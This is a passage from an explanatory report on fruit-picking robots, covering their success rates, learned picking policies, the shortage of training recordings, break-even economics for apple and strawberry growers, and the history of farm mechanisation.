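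Better trees may explain some of that gain, since the 2024 trials were in Michigan and the 2025 trials in Washington. They probably also explain part of the rise from 52%, because in 2021 the group used a university orchard where leaves and branches hid much of the fruit. The next robot's results varied by 17 points between orchards, more than half of the total improvement since 2021. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a different team's robot had already picked 84% of the 150 apples it attempted in a trellised orchard, in work published in 2017. So in favourable orchards, the success rate on attempted fruit has hardly changed in almost a decade.

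The clearest improvement is in the camera system. When the group reviewed videos of its 2024 trials, it listed strong sunlight as a factor in 101 failures. It had eliminated this type of failure by 2025. The newer software locates apples in clear view with an average error of about 1 mm, compared with 5 mm for the older method, but it is no better at locating partly hidden apples.

Individual arms have not become faster. The 2021 arm took 3.6 seconds for a successful pick, about half as long as a 2025 arm takes for an attempt. The 2021 arm failed much more often, but assuming its failures took as long as its successes, it still picked an apple every 6.9 seconds on average. A single 2025 arm picks one every 9.4 seconds, so the newer robot is faster overall only because it has two arms.

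Branches remain a problem. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues planned to develop software that would detect branches and steer the arm around them. The 2025 paper describes this as work in progress, and the 2026 paper still lists it as future work. This is hard because the arm often has to push through leaves and thin twigs, which it can do safely, but it must not hit a trunk or a trellis wire. The software would have to tell these obstacles apart and predict how the apple will move when a twig bends.

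### How the difficulty changes with the crop

Apples are fairly easy for a robot to pick. They are firm and round, and they hang from trees that growers can train into a convenient shape. Other crops are harder, for various reasons.

Kiwifruit hang in clusters from an overhead canopy, and the New Zealand robot reached up for them with four arms. The project aimed to pick more than 80% of the available fruit, at one kiwifruit per second per arm. In the 2018 season, according to Bell, the robot picked 56%, dropped 9% and left 35% on the vines.

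The dropped fruit shows how one pick can spoil the next. The robot's hand sometimes hit a neighbouring kiwifruit on the way up. At other times it gripped only part of the fruit and flung it aside, or pulled so hard that the canopy shook and other fruit fell. Each pick also moves the remaining fruit, because kiwifruit in a cluster lean on each other and the whole canopy rises as it loses weight. The robot picked several fruit from one set of pictures, so by the second or third pick, the positions could be out of date.

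Over three seasons, the team replaced the robot's vision software with successively more accurate neural networks, but Bell saw no obvious improvement in the harvest. The robot picked just over 51% of the fruit in the first season and 56% in the third. This is strong evidence that recognising the fruit was not the main obstacle, although this may not hold for other crops. Bell built a second robot with a more flexible arm that could reach more than 80% of the fruit, compared with less than 70% for the original design. The robot may not pick every kiwifruit it can reach, but changing the arm did more to make the goal achievable than three seasons of better software.

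Leaves are the main problem for a robot picking strawberries, because the plants grow close to the ground and the ripe berries often lie under them. Zixuan He, then a doctoral student at Washington State University, noticed that workers sweep the leaves aside by hand before picking, and fitted a robot with a fan to do the same. *Efforts Towards Effective Robotic Strawberry Harvesting* reports a picking success rate in open fields of 58.1% without the fan and 73.9% with it. The trials took place in Huizhou, China, according to GeekWire's *WSU researchers develop an AI robot that uses a puff of air*.

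That is a large gain from a simple device, but it is unclear what the percentages measure. He's dissertation calls them success rates, which might cover only the berries the robot attempted, while Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* describes them as shares of the ripe fruit. The robot took 20 seconds per berry. He hopes to cut this to about seven, according to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*. Vougioukas considers the evidence on moving leaves with air or mechanical devices inconclusive so far, because researchers have tested this only sporadically.

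Vougioukas regards occlusion as the greatest challenge in robotic harvesting. A strawberry picker deals with it by moving her head, lifting the leaves, feeling for the berries underneath and picking them, all in one quick movement. The apple robot looks first and then moves, without a camera on the arm to correct its aim. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding one, but that wouldn't enable the robot to move leaves aside. Some researchers hope that robots will learn from examples to combine looking and touching, as people do.

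Growers can also keep the fruit clear of the leaves. Many strawberry robots work on plants in raised troughs, where the berries hang over the side. Washington State University notes that simpler robots can pick these berries.

A greenhouse does not solve the problem by itself, as an older project with sweet peppers showed. The SWEEPER robot ran on rails through a commercial greenhouse. Its designers had intended it for plants with a single stem, few leaves in the way and peppers that didn't grow in clusters. *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (Arad, Balendonck and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week test on 262 peppers. The robot harvested 61% of the peppers in the crop conditions that suited it best, but only 18% in the grower's normal crop.

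The same robot was more than three times as successful when the plants suited it. It took 24 seconds per pepper, and spent about half of that putting the pepper in a container and moving along the row. These results are old, and a newer robot would probably do better. But the gap between 61% and 18% is a reason to be cautious about any success rate reported without a description of the plants.

### Speed, bruising and the share picked

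Shaking the tree is the quickest way to get apples off it. Engineers have tried this with a catching surface underneath, but it bruises too many apples for the fresh market. Picking apples one at a time protects them but is much slower. A robot that picks this way still has to balance speed, damage, and the amount of fruit it leaves behind.

Moving the arms faster saves limited time, because much of the picking cycle consists of waiting for suction, twisting the stem and letting go of the apple. In 2024 the Michigan State and USDA group ran its arms at 60% of full speed to avoid damaging the trees. In 2025 it ran them at 95%, and the time per attempt fell by only 9%, though the new arms had further to travel, which offset some of the gain.

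The Nicoter results show more bruises and punctures on apples at 60% speed than at 95%, even though a harder knock makes a worse bruise. The engineers tested only three batches at each speed, and differences between batches could easily produce a gap of this size, so the results are weak evidence that speed is good for apples. The kiwifruit robot gives better reason for caution about speed, because its hand knocked fruit down as it moved in. Bell advised moving quickly through open space and slowing down near the fruit.

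The conflict between speed and the share of apples picked is harder to avoid, because the last apples on a tree are the most difficult to pick. Suppose an attempt takes 7.5 seconds, and the robot succeeds nine times out of ten with apples in plain view but only three times out of ten with badly hidden ones. It would spend about 8 seconds of arm time on each visible apple it picked and 25 seconds on each hidden one. A grower in a hurry would do better to let the robot pick the visible apples and move on to the next tree, leaving the hidden ones for people.

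Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the software could estimate the chance of successfully picking each apple and skip the worst prospects. This would save time and raise the per-attempt success rate even if the robot picked no more apples, but it would leave more fruit on the tree. A robot that attempted only the ten easiest apples on each tree could have a success rate close to 100% and still be nearly useless to a grower.

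Targets can have the same weakness. Bell notes that the kiwifruit project set goals for speed and for the share of fruit picked, but no limit on how much fruit the robot could damage or drop. The robot could have met both goals by picking 81% of the crop quickly and knocking the other 19% onto the ground.

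## Whether robots can learn to pick from data

In the apple-picking robot that Zhu and colleagues tested in Washington, a neural network learned to recognise apples from pictures, but engineers wrote the rules for moving the arm. In robot learning, a network learns the movements too, so engineers don't have to write a rule for pushing past a twig if the training examples show someone doing it.

### From camera images to movements

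In imitation learning, a person steers a robot's arm through a task by remote control, often a hundred times or more. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict the next commands from the images and joint positions. Engineers call the trained network a policy.

When a robot learns by copying people in this way, a small error can take the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, where the policy is likely to make a bigger error. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used design, predicts a sequence of movements at once, which keeps the motion consistent. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement, which helps when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach to the left of a leaf and half to the right,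 a policy that averages them will drive the arm into the leaf.

Vision-language-action models add written instructions and much more training data. Engineers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings from many robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in views from up to four cameras, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It can also use a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It outputs the next 50 movement commands, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots, and predicts again before the robot has used them all.

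The training recordings for π0.7 include failed attempts. People rate the quality of each recording from 1 to 5, and when the robot is working, its engineers always request a 5. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix, which are also vision-language-action models.

### The HarvestPoint-ACT experiment

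*HarvestPoint-ACT*, an August 2026 experiment by Hu, Li and colleagues, shows how well a policy can pick fruit by copying demonstrations, and where it fails. The team used magnets to hang artificial oranges on an artificial tree in a laboratory. They recorded 100 demonstrations, trained five policies on them, and gave each policy the same 25 attempts across four layouts of fruit.

Four of the policies had to work out from the camera image where to close the gripper. They were standard ACT, ACT with all the fruit marked in the image, Diffusion Policy, and SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model. They reached the scheduled orange in 76% to 84% of attempts but never picked it. Each time, the gripper closed before its fingers touched the fruit.

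The fifth policy, HarvestPoint-ACT, used the ACT network with eight extra numbers as input. Separate software found the oranges, chose one that was close and not badly hidden, and used a depth camera to calculate where the gripper should close. The eight numbers gave the position of that point, its direction and distance from the gripper, whether the camera had just seen the fruit, and how confident the software was. If a leaf then hid the orange, the system kept the last known position. This policy reached the orange in 92% of attempts and delivered it to the bin in 88%, taking 21.5 seconds on average when it succeeded. (The paper also mentions a limit of ten seconds per attempt, which doesn't fit that average.)

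The gap between 22 successes and none is far too large to be luck, even with 25 attempts each, but it is less clear which of the extra numbers made the difference. Hu and colleagues say the other policies failed because they had no measurement of how far away the fruit was, which is consistent with the gripper closing too early. But HarvestPoint-ACT was also given the location of the orange to pick, and the experiment didn't test the two kinds of information separately.

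The mock-up is a fair way to compare policies, but it provides little evidence of how any of them would do in an orchard. A magnet releases at the same pull every time, while a real stem may hold or tear the skin. Artificial fruit doesn't bruise, so the team couldn't measure damage. They chose oranges because they stand out against leaves, which made the fruit much easier to find. There was also no wind or changing sunlight. The system relies on the fruit barely moving as the arm approaches, but in the New Zealand kiwifruit trials each pick shifted the surrounding fruit.

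### Learned picking on real plants

Robots had already picked real fruit with policies much like the four that failed. In *HarvestFlex*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted three vision-language-action models to a commercial strawberry greenhouse in Beijing, using less than four hours of demonstrations. The best model, π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials without measuring depth.

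So a policy can work without a depth camera. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Hu's robot had a single camera on its wrist, while Zhao's had three. Several views of a berry give clues to its distance, as two eyes do. When Zhao and colleagues used only one fixed camera, success fell to 10%. With two fixed cameras and none on the wrist, it was 42%. Their gripper also needed less precise positioning, because it enclosed the berry in soft silicone.

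Conventional software still did better in the same greenhouse. It succeeded in 89% of trials and took 8.3 seconds per pick, compared with 32.6 for the learned policy, and damage to the fruit was about the same. The learned policy was good at finding berries, and most of its failures came when it had to enclose and detach them. Its one advantage was that it tried again if a berry didn't come off, whereas the conventional system often continued to the placing step without a berry.

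Zhao and colleagues argue that the main advantage of learning is easier development, because one person can adapt a policy in a fraction of the time a team needs to build a conventional system. That could matter a great deal in farming, where there are many crops and few bring in enough money to fund their own engineering team.

Other trials show the same contrast between reaching and detaching. In *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026), Rai, Lee and colleagues trained a cheap arm to grip strawberries by the stem, which is 1.3 to 3 mm thick. After 130 demonstrations, the arm approached the plant consistently but did not reliably detach the fruit, partly because the demonstrations also stopped short of detaching it. The team lacked a suitable gripper for that step.

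Simulation can replace some of the demonstrations. In *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bashir, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm by trial and error in a simulator, then used it in a real greenhouse. The arm reached the berry 96.6% of the time, and the whole system had an 84.3% success rate in trials on 281 strawberries. But the arm learned only to move to a target position, because the simulator contained no stems to pull. To learn picking in simulation, a robot would have to practise on stems that move like real ones, and Rai and colleagues found that simulated plants fail to reproduce the way a strawberry stem moves.

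Results from open fields are older and much worse. *Autonomous Robotic Pepper Harvesting* (Kim, Silwal and Kantor, 2024) describes a robot trained on 300 demonstrations in an Iowa pepper field. It succeeded 29% of the time and took about 32 seconds per pepper, after a person had parked it beside the plant and pointed the gripper at the target. A robot built today would probably do better, but greenhouse results may not hold outdoors.

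### The shortage of recordings

Four hours of demonstrations produced a 74% success rate, and far more data might raise it. Language models improved enormously with more text, but that text already existed because people had written it for their own purposes. There is no comparable stock of recordings that match what a robot saw with how it moved.

Robots have far less training data than vision-language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings.

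The number shows how little robot data exists, but it is a poor forecast because the rate of data collection isn't fixed. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would close the gap in ten years. A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot, especially if it starts from a model already trained on web data, as π0.5 did.

Goldberg doubts there is an easy substitute for real recordings. Simulators work well for robots that fly or walk, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise finger movements from a flat picture is very hard. Goldberg recommends putting robots to work with a mixture of learning and conventional engineering, then using the data they collect to improve them. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from parcel-sorting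 machines.

This remedy is hard to apply to fruit. A parcel sorter that drops something a few times an hour is still worth paying for, so it stays in use and keeps recording data. Few growers pay for picking robots, so few of these robots are collecting data. The robots that already patrol strawberry farms to count fruit or treat disease collect plenty of images, but no data on how to pull a berry off.

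Picking is also hard to practice. An operator can fold and unfold the same towel repeatedly, but as Kim and colleagues point out, "a harvested apple cannot be reattached." Practice on real crops is limited to the harvest season, which for Florida strawberries runs from October to mid-March, according to Rai and colleagues. Many orchard crops are ripe for only a few weeks.

A short harvest season still leaves time to collect a lot of data. Kim's team recorded its 300 demonstrations in two days, using a handheld gripper fitted with a camera instead of a robot. At that pace, a hundred workers could record about 450,000 in a month. The season is a bigger problem for testing. A team that finds a fault in the last week of harvest has to wait most of a year to test the fix on real fruit, or take the robot to the other hemisphere.

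### What cameras don't record

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks most of the recordings now being made are the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that learning from data succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture and store them in a form that preserved what people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal listeners need in order to understand it, but no one has done the same for touch.

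The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train humanoid robots on video of people at work, will not make them dexterous that way. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years off.

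Brooks is persuasive about humanoids, though his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. His argument applies less well to fruit picking, because a picking robot doesn't need a human hand. The policy controlling the Beijing gripper had no touch data to use, yet the gripper's soft silicone kept damage low. The woman in the experiment also lit the match eventually. Touch probably matters most for fruit buried in leaves, where a human picker feels for the berry and a camera shows very little. It would also help a robot detect that a stem is about to tear.

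### General models in unfamiliar places

Physical Intelligence has the most encouraging results. Ai and colleagues tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, and report a high success rate on instructions of three to six steps. The model also folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry folding. It did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. However, the company was testing its own product on tasks it chose.

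This kind of model did worse in a much larger test by outsiders. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, parks and factories, in September and October 2026. Staff at each site made up a task using the objects there. Without training for the specific task, no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. Success was 31% on the tasks that staff rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. The test included π0.5 but not π0.7, which might have done better.

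Results improved when the models were first trained on demonstrations of the tasks. After 100 demonstrations of each task, π0.5 completed 84% of trials with one type of robot arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot. But the team recorded those demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot. Current models can quickly learn a particular job in a particular place, but they still perform badly in a new place without further training. With a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks even after the demonstrations, which is some support for Brooks.

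General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well. On average, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 11 to 12 percentage points further through the same tasks than models built specifically for robots. But in *OmniAct* (2026), a simulated test on unfamiliar robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 65% for a specialised policy on the same kinds of task.

Robots are improving fastest at working out what to do. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the π0.5 model moved a named object to the right place in 19 of 20 trials, but failed every time the instruction described the object indirectly, for example as something that controls a cursor. A newer system, Pigey, succeeded in all of the trials with indirect descriptions. This ability should help a robot decide which strawberries are ripe, but the objects in these trials were loose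 on a table, not attached to a plant.

### What would count as success outdoors

Robots are getting better at learning to pick from data, but progress is uneven. An arm can now learn to reach for fruit from a hundred demonstrations, and to pick strawberries in one greenhouse from a few hours of them. Detaching the fruit is still the weak point, and the learned policy in Beijing was slower and less successful than conventional software. But that policy was still improving when training stopped, and its success rate had risen from 50% to 74% over the last third of training. It is therefore risky to assume that the gap will last, particularly if advanced AI speeds up robotics as some people expect.

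The most informative measurement would be picking efficiency on a commercial farm where the developers had collected no training data. Someone would count all the ripe fruit in a set of rows before the robot started, then record how much it picked, how long it took and how much was fit to sell. The robot would have to work through wind, rain and low sun, and a human crew would pick similar rows for comparison.

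Even the Iowa trial did not test the robot on an unfamiliar farm. The robot learned on half of the rows that the university provided and was tested on the other half. A robot that did well on one unfamiliar farm would still need to do well on a second and a third. If each new farm requires another hundred demonstrations, growers will still have to pay to adapt the robot to each farm, though the training would cost less than the engineering they once paid for.

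## What a picking robot must do to pay for itself

A robot that can pick on any farm still has to cost less than the people it replaces. An apple-picking robot from Munckhof, a Dutch maker of orchard machinery, met all its technical targets in 2024, according to *Apple-picking robot evaluation* (NXTGEN Hightech, 2025), a summary from the Dutch research programme behind the tests. But picking cost more than the project's target of €2.00 a kilogram. The robot picked faster in 2025, which lowered the cost, but Tummers (2026) found in *Evaluation Report* that robotic picking still cost more than picking by hand.

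Even €2.00 a kilogram would be far too much for a commercial grower. Kortstee, van Dalfsen and Bondt estimate in *Economische validatie & innovatieadoptie* that people pick pears for about 10 cents a kilogram. Picking apples may cost somewhat more or less, but not twenty times as much, so the target was presumably a milestone for a prototype.

A picking robot that works can still lose money. It pays for itself only if the wages it saves each year exceed the combined total of the value of the fruit it spoils, its running costs and the yearly cost of owning it.

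### The break-even model

*Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this rule for apples in Washington State. Apple robots had no market price, so the paper calculates a break-even price, the most a grower could pay for a robot and still earn the same profit as with hand picking.

Revenue per acre depends on how many apples come off the trees and how many of those are good enough to sell fresh:

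Revenue = Y × E × [G × P + (1 − G) × C]

Y is the yield in bins per acre, and a bin holds 925 pounds of apples. E is the picking efficiency and G is the packout rate. P is the price of a bin of fresh-market apples, and C is the much lower price that processors pay for the rest. The cost of picking is simpler:

Picking cost = Y × E × H × W

H is the hours needed to fill a bin and W is the hourly wage. For a robot, H is machine time and W is the operator's wage divided by the number of robots the operator looks after. The grower also pays for packing and the robot's fuel and maintenance. Other costs, such as pruning, are the same for hand and robot picking, so they cancel out.

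E is 100% with hand picking. Charlton and colleagues assume that a robot picks 60% of the apples and a crew picks the rest, so each formula applies twice, once to the robot's apples and once to the crew's. The most the robot can be worth per year is the difference in annual profit between this arrangement and hand picking alone, before subtracting the robot's cost.

An acre of Gala apples yields 80 bins, of which the robot picks 48. The packout rate, or the share of picked fruit that can be sold fresh, is 80% for people and 75% for the robot. With the robot, 2.4 more of those 48 bins therefore go to processors at $64.75 a bin instead of to the fresh market at $481, which costs the grower $999 an acre.

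A person takes 1.5 hours to fill a bin and costs $18.79 an hour. A robot with nine arms, each picking an apple every five seconds, takes 0.32 hours, and one operator at $26.31 an hour runs two robots. The grower saves $1,148 in picking wages and $389 in packing charges, but spends $405 on fuel and maintenance. Overhead and interest bring the net saving to $1,247. Subtracting the $999 of lost revenue leaves $248.42 per acre per year to pay for the robot.

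A robot that covers 40.5 acres a year for ten years breaks even at a price of $79,046 if the interest rate is 5%. Before Advanced Farm closed, Courtney reported in Good Fruit Grower that the company expected its apple robot to cost about $300,000.

A robot that matches the cost of hand picking can still leave a grower losing money. In the same budget, a Gala orchard picked by hand loses $10,721 an acre once fixed costs such as land and interest are included. A grower with such losses may have good reason to want a cheaper harvest but no money to invest in one.

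### Why small changes move the price so much

The $248 gain is a small difference between much larger sums, so a modest change in any of them can double or eliminate it. A 25% rise in wages increases the wage saving by a quarter, or about $316 an acre including overhead and interest. That is more than the original gain, so the break-even price rises by 127%. Charlton and colleagues tested several other changes, one at a time.

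| Change from the baseline | Break-even price of a robot for Gala |
|---|---|
| None | $79,046 |
| Wages 25% higher | $179,734 |
| Each arm picks an apple every 3 seconds, not 5 | $155,281 |
| Robot picks 80% of the crop, not 60% | $113,190 |
| One operator per robot, not one for two | $7,190 |
| Robot lowers packout by 2.5 points, not 5 | $169,841 |
| Robot lowers packout by 7.5 points, not 5 | −$11,749 |

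A negative price means that the grower would lose money even if the robot were free.

The 25% wage rise has more or less happened already. A 2025 Washington State University budget puts the cost of a picker at $23.75 an hour, 26% above the study's figure. But to justify a $300,000 robot, wages would have to rise by about 55%, to $29 an hour, on the study's other assumptions.

Damage is the more worrying entry in the table because the range Charlton and colleagues tested is realistic. If packers rejected every punctured apple from the storage test by Zhu and colleagues, the robot would lower packout by about five percentage points at its higher speed, as the baseline assumes, and by more than twelve at its lower speed. The larger loss would make the robot worthless to a Gala grower.

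A picking robot is an even worse investment for Honeycrisp apples. They bruise more easily than Gala, so the robot damages more of them, and they sell for more, so each damaged apple costs the grower more. Hand picking earns a profit of $4,769 an acre, while robotic picking earns $4,416 before the cost of the robot. To match the profit from hand picking, the grower would have to be paid about $112,000 to take the machine. If the robot lowered packout by only 1.7 points, the grower could afford to pay $150,000 for it.

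Growers of expensive fruit can best afford a picking robot, but they also lose the most when it handles the fruit badly.

### The apples that the robot leaves

If the robot picks 60% of the crop, the grower still has to recruit a crew every autumn, though a smaller one, to pick the rest. The remaining 32 bins an acre would sell for about $12,700. After the costs of picking, hauling and packing, they are worth roughly $3,100 to the grower, which is more than twelve times the gain from using the robot and too much to abandon just to do without a crew.

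Charlton and colleagues assume that this crew works as fast as it would in a full orchard. That is doubtful, because the robot picks the easy apples and leaves the hidden ones scattered over the same number of trees. Stavros Vougioukas, a co-author of the study, told UC Davis that workers won't be as productive in an orchard where half the fruit is gone, and that growers would have to pay them differently.

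The crew costs $902 an acre. If the fruit the robot leaves behind cost just 25% more per bin to pick, the robot's gain would disappear.

The study also assumes that a robot can pick by colour without slowing down. Crews pick many apple varieties in two passes, taking the red apples first and returning for the rest once they have ripened. The robot that Zhu and colleagues tested can't yet judge ripeness, so it couldn't do the first pass properly.

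### How fast a robot has to be

The more recent budget, by Washington State University economist Karina Gallardo, who also co-wrote the study, assumes larger apples, with 1,542 to a bin instead of about 2,100 (Gallardo 2025, in *Research on People and Machines*). A person takes 1.56 hours to fill a bin, or about 3.6 seconds per apple.

At 7.53 seconds per attempt and 80% success, each arm of the robot in the Washington trials picked an apple every 9.4 seconds, so two arms that never waited for each other would pick one every 4.7 seconds. At that rate, the robot would take 2.0 hours to fill a bin, not counting the time spent driving between trees. One person with a ladder is faster. The robot also needs an operator, who at Gallardo's rate of $33.25 an hour would alone cost $67 a bin, compared with $37 for a hand picker.

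Charlton (2026), in *Agricultural Robots and H-2A*, reports that in recent trials by the same research project, the robot picked 70% to 75% of the apples in the orchard. Its fastest time was 3.6 seconds per apple, which is about a person's average.

A robot with more arms could pay for itself more easily. Gallardo assumes eight arms, each picking an apple every four seconds, and adds 30% for idle time. This robot fills a bin in 0.28 hours, so the operator costs only about $9 a bin. It picks 75% of the crop, covers about 54 acres a season, and leaves the grower $835 an acre better off before paying for the robot. With the same interest rate and ten-year life as in the earlier study, its break-even price would be about $350,000, enough to buy the machine that Advanced Farm had in mind.

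That is more than four times the earlier break-even price, even without any improvement in actual robots. The increase comes from a higher wage, bigger apples and faster assumed arms. Recalculating Gallardo's budget with one change at a time shows how much each assumption affects the break-even price.

| Change to Gallardo's assumptions | Gain per acre, before paying for the robot |
|---|---|
| None | $835 |
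| Operator's wage 25% higher | $682 |
| Idle time of 60%, not 30% | $610 |
| Robot lowers packout by 10 points, not 5 | $198 |
| Leftover apples take twice as long to pick | $20 |
| Each arm delivers an apple every 9.4 seconds, not 4 | −$484 |

The time per apple matters most, and it is the assumption furthest from what Zhu and colleagues measured. At the speed and success rate they measured, the grower would lose almost $500 an acre even if the robot were free and its eight arms worked together perfectly. Each arm would have to deliver an apple every 7.4 seconds to cover the robot's running costs, and every 4.3 seconds to pay for a $300,000 machine as well.

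Some developers are aiming for about that speed. According to NXTGEN Hightech's *Robotisation requires a predictably structured orchard*, Munckhof's robot picks an apple roughly every 6.5 seconds and harvests half the crop, and the company hopes to reach three to four seconds and 70% of the crop within three to four years. The arms of the AgriDynamics prototype due in Washington already take three to four seconds in testing, which would be fast enough if they can keep that pace in an orchard and rarely miss.

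Speeds calculated in advance may be too high, though. Zhu and colleagues calculated that their 2024 robot could pick an apple every 2.25 seconds with both arms working in parallel, but in the orchard each attempt took more than twice as long. Eight arms have more chances than two to block each other, or to run out of apples while a neighbouring arm is still busy.

Gallardo's budget also includes a cheaper alternative to the robot, which is to have a hand-picking crew remove defective apples in the field. This saves money because growers pay packing houses to receive apples that turn out to be unfit for sale. If the crew removes defective apples equal to 15% of the crop, the grower is $970 an acre better off, compared with $835 for a robot that doesn't sort. A robot with a built-in sorter that removes the same share makes the grower $2,339 an acre better off, but much of that gain comes from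 the sorting.

### A machine that works three months a year

A grower stops paying a picking crew when the harvest ends, but a robot costs money all year. At 5% interest over ten years, a $300,000 robot costs about $38,000 a year. Gallardo and the 2025 study both assume the robot works 900 hours a year, which Charlton and colleagues describe as 90 ten-hour days. Owning the robot therefore costs $42 per hour of work, more than the operator's wage.

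Ninety days is a long harvest. Growers can stretch the season by planting varieties that ripen at different times, but a single variety may be ready for only a few weeks. Kortstee and colleagues considered Conference pears in the Netherlands, where the harvest lasts three weeks. Even at 20 hours a day, a $300,000 robot would work only 420 hours in that time, so it would cost $91 an hour to own.

Kortstee and colleagues assumed a cheaper robot, at €150,000 including the arm, and charged only a fifth of its costs to the pear harvest. Picking still cost 14 cents a kilogram, excluding supervision, compared with 10 cents by hand. Other work during the year, such as winter pruning, would have to cover the remaining four-fifths. They therefore argue for a robot arm that can do several jobs. This is a sensible way to spread the cost, but it requires automating pruning as well as picking.

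A short season also limits how many acres one robot can serve. In an example from Gallardo's worksheet, picking a 100-acre plot in three days would take 519 people. The worksheet lists two robots for the same plot, but that assumes a 900-hour season. Finishing in three days, at 16 hours a day, would take about 35. With only two, most of the fruit would have to wait, and Vougioukas and colleagues note that a delay of even a few days can lower its quality and value. Australian researchers now include this loss in their model of robotic harvesting as a "timeliness" cost, alongside the costs of owning and running the machine, according to FreshPlaza's *Robotic harvesting tested for pome fruit viability*.

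Breakdowns and preparation also use up part of the season. In one Dutch trial, a broccoli-harvesting robot took about two hours to set up. The report on the trial, NXTGEN Hightech's *Testing quality of a broccoli harvesting robot*, recommends that future tests count turning, transport, setup and downtime as well as harvesting time.

Leaving this time out can make a robot look much better than it is. In the 2025 apple study, 900 hours spread over 40.5 acres comes to 22 hours an acre, but the budget includes only 16 hours of operator time. If the grower also has to pay the operator for the other six, the break-even price falls from $79,000 to about $48,000.

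Smaller farms could rent a robot or hire a company to pick for them, which Charlton suggests would help them stay in business. Sharing a robot spreads its cost over more acres, but only if the farms' fruit ripens at different times, because neighbours who grow the same variety will all want the robot in the same week.

### An earlier verdict on strawberries

Strawberries have a much longer harvest than most orchard fruit, so they should suit an expensive machine better. In *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology*, Delbridge (2021) tested this for a 50-acre California field where picking runs from April to October. The robot in the analysis had 16 arms and cost $500,000, plus $50,000 a year for repairs. Delbridge based the assumptions on interviews with Harvest CROO and Agrobot in early 2019.

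Hand picking was far more profitable, earning the grower $3,992 an acre when pickers were paid $1.90 a tray. With a robot that took ten seconds per berry with each arm and found 70% of the crop, the grower lost $3,466 an acre. When a crew followed the robot to pick what it had missed, the grower made $164 an acre if the crew was paid one and a half times the normal rate per tray, and lost $1,253 if it was paid double.

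At that wage, a robot working without a follow-up crew beat hand picking only if it took seven seconds per berry and found 90% of the crop, the best performance that Delbridge considered. Higher wages made the robot more competitive, but the grower could still lose money with either method. At $2.70 a tray, a robot that took ten seconds per berry and found 80% of the crop lost $3,810 an acre, while hand picking lost $3,963. A grower facing those figures might well give up strawberries instead of buying a robot.

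Even with the long season, a robot big enough for the peak would have too little to do in spring and autumn, because strawberry plants don't produce evenly from month to month. Delbridge instead assumed a robot that stayed busy all season, with ordinary crews picking the acres it couldn't reach in the peak months. Under that assumption, the half-million-dollar robot would pick 10% to 50% of the field's strawberries, depending on its speed and efficiency.

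## Farm work that machines took over

Machines took over most farm work within about a century, but fruit picking is an exception. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. The amount of farmland barely changed over that period.

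Machines explain only part of this decline. Agriculture's share of employment also falls when other industries grow, and many farm workers left for better jobs in the cities. But machines did remove a great deal of work, often without doing what the workers had done.

### Horses, wheat and cotton

In 1920, 3.6% of American farms had a tractor. The share rose to 46.9% by 1950 and 80.8% by 1969. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year. That is equivalent to about 1.7 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

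Much of the labor that tractors saved was outside the fields. In 1944, compared with the years around 1920, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of looking after horses and mules. Farmers saved another 1.1 billion hours by growing less feed for the animals. The work of caring for horses disappeared because tractors replaced the horses, without anyone building a machine that could groom them.

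The combine harvester took much longer to spread. Hiram Moore built one in Michigan in 1835, but wheat in the humid Midwest was dry enough to combine only when it was dead ripe, and leaving it in the field that long was risky. California's dry summers removed this problem. Roy Bainer, dean of engineering at the University of California, Davis, recounted this history in a 1969 talk published with Sims' *Introduction to the Symposium*. A Moore combine reached California by ship in 1854 and harvested 600 acres. Two years later, it caught fire because it lacked proper lubrication, and the fire burned the wheat field.

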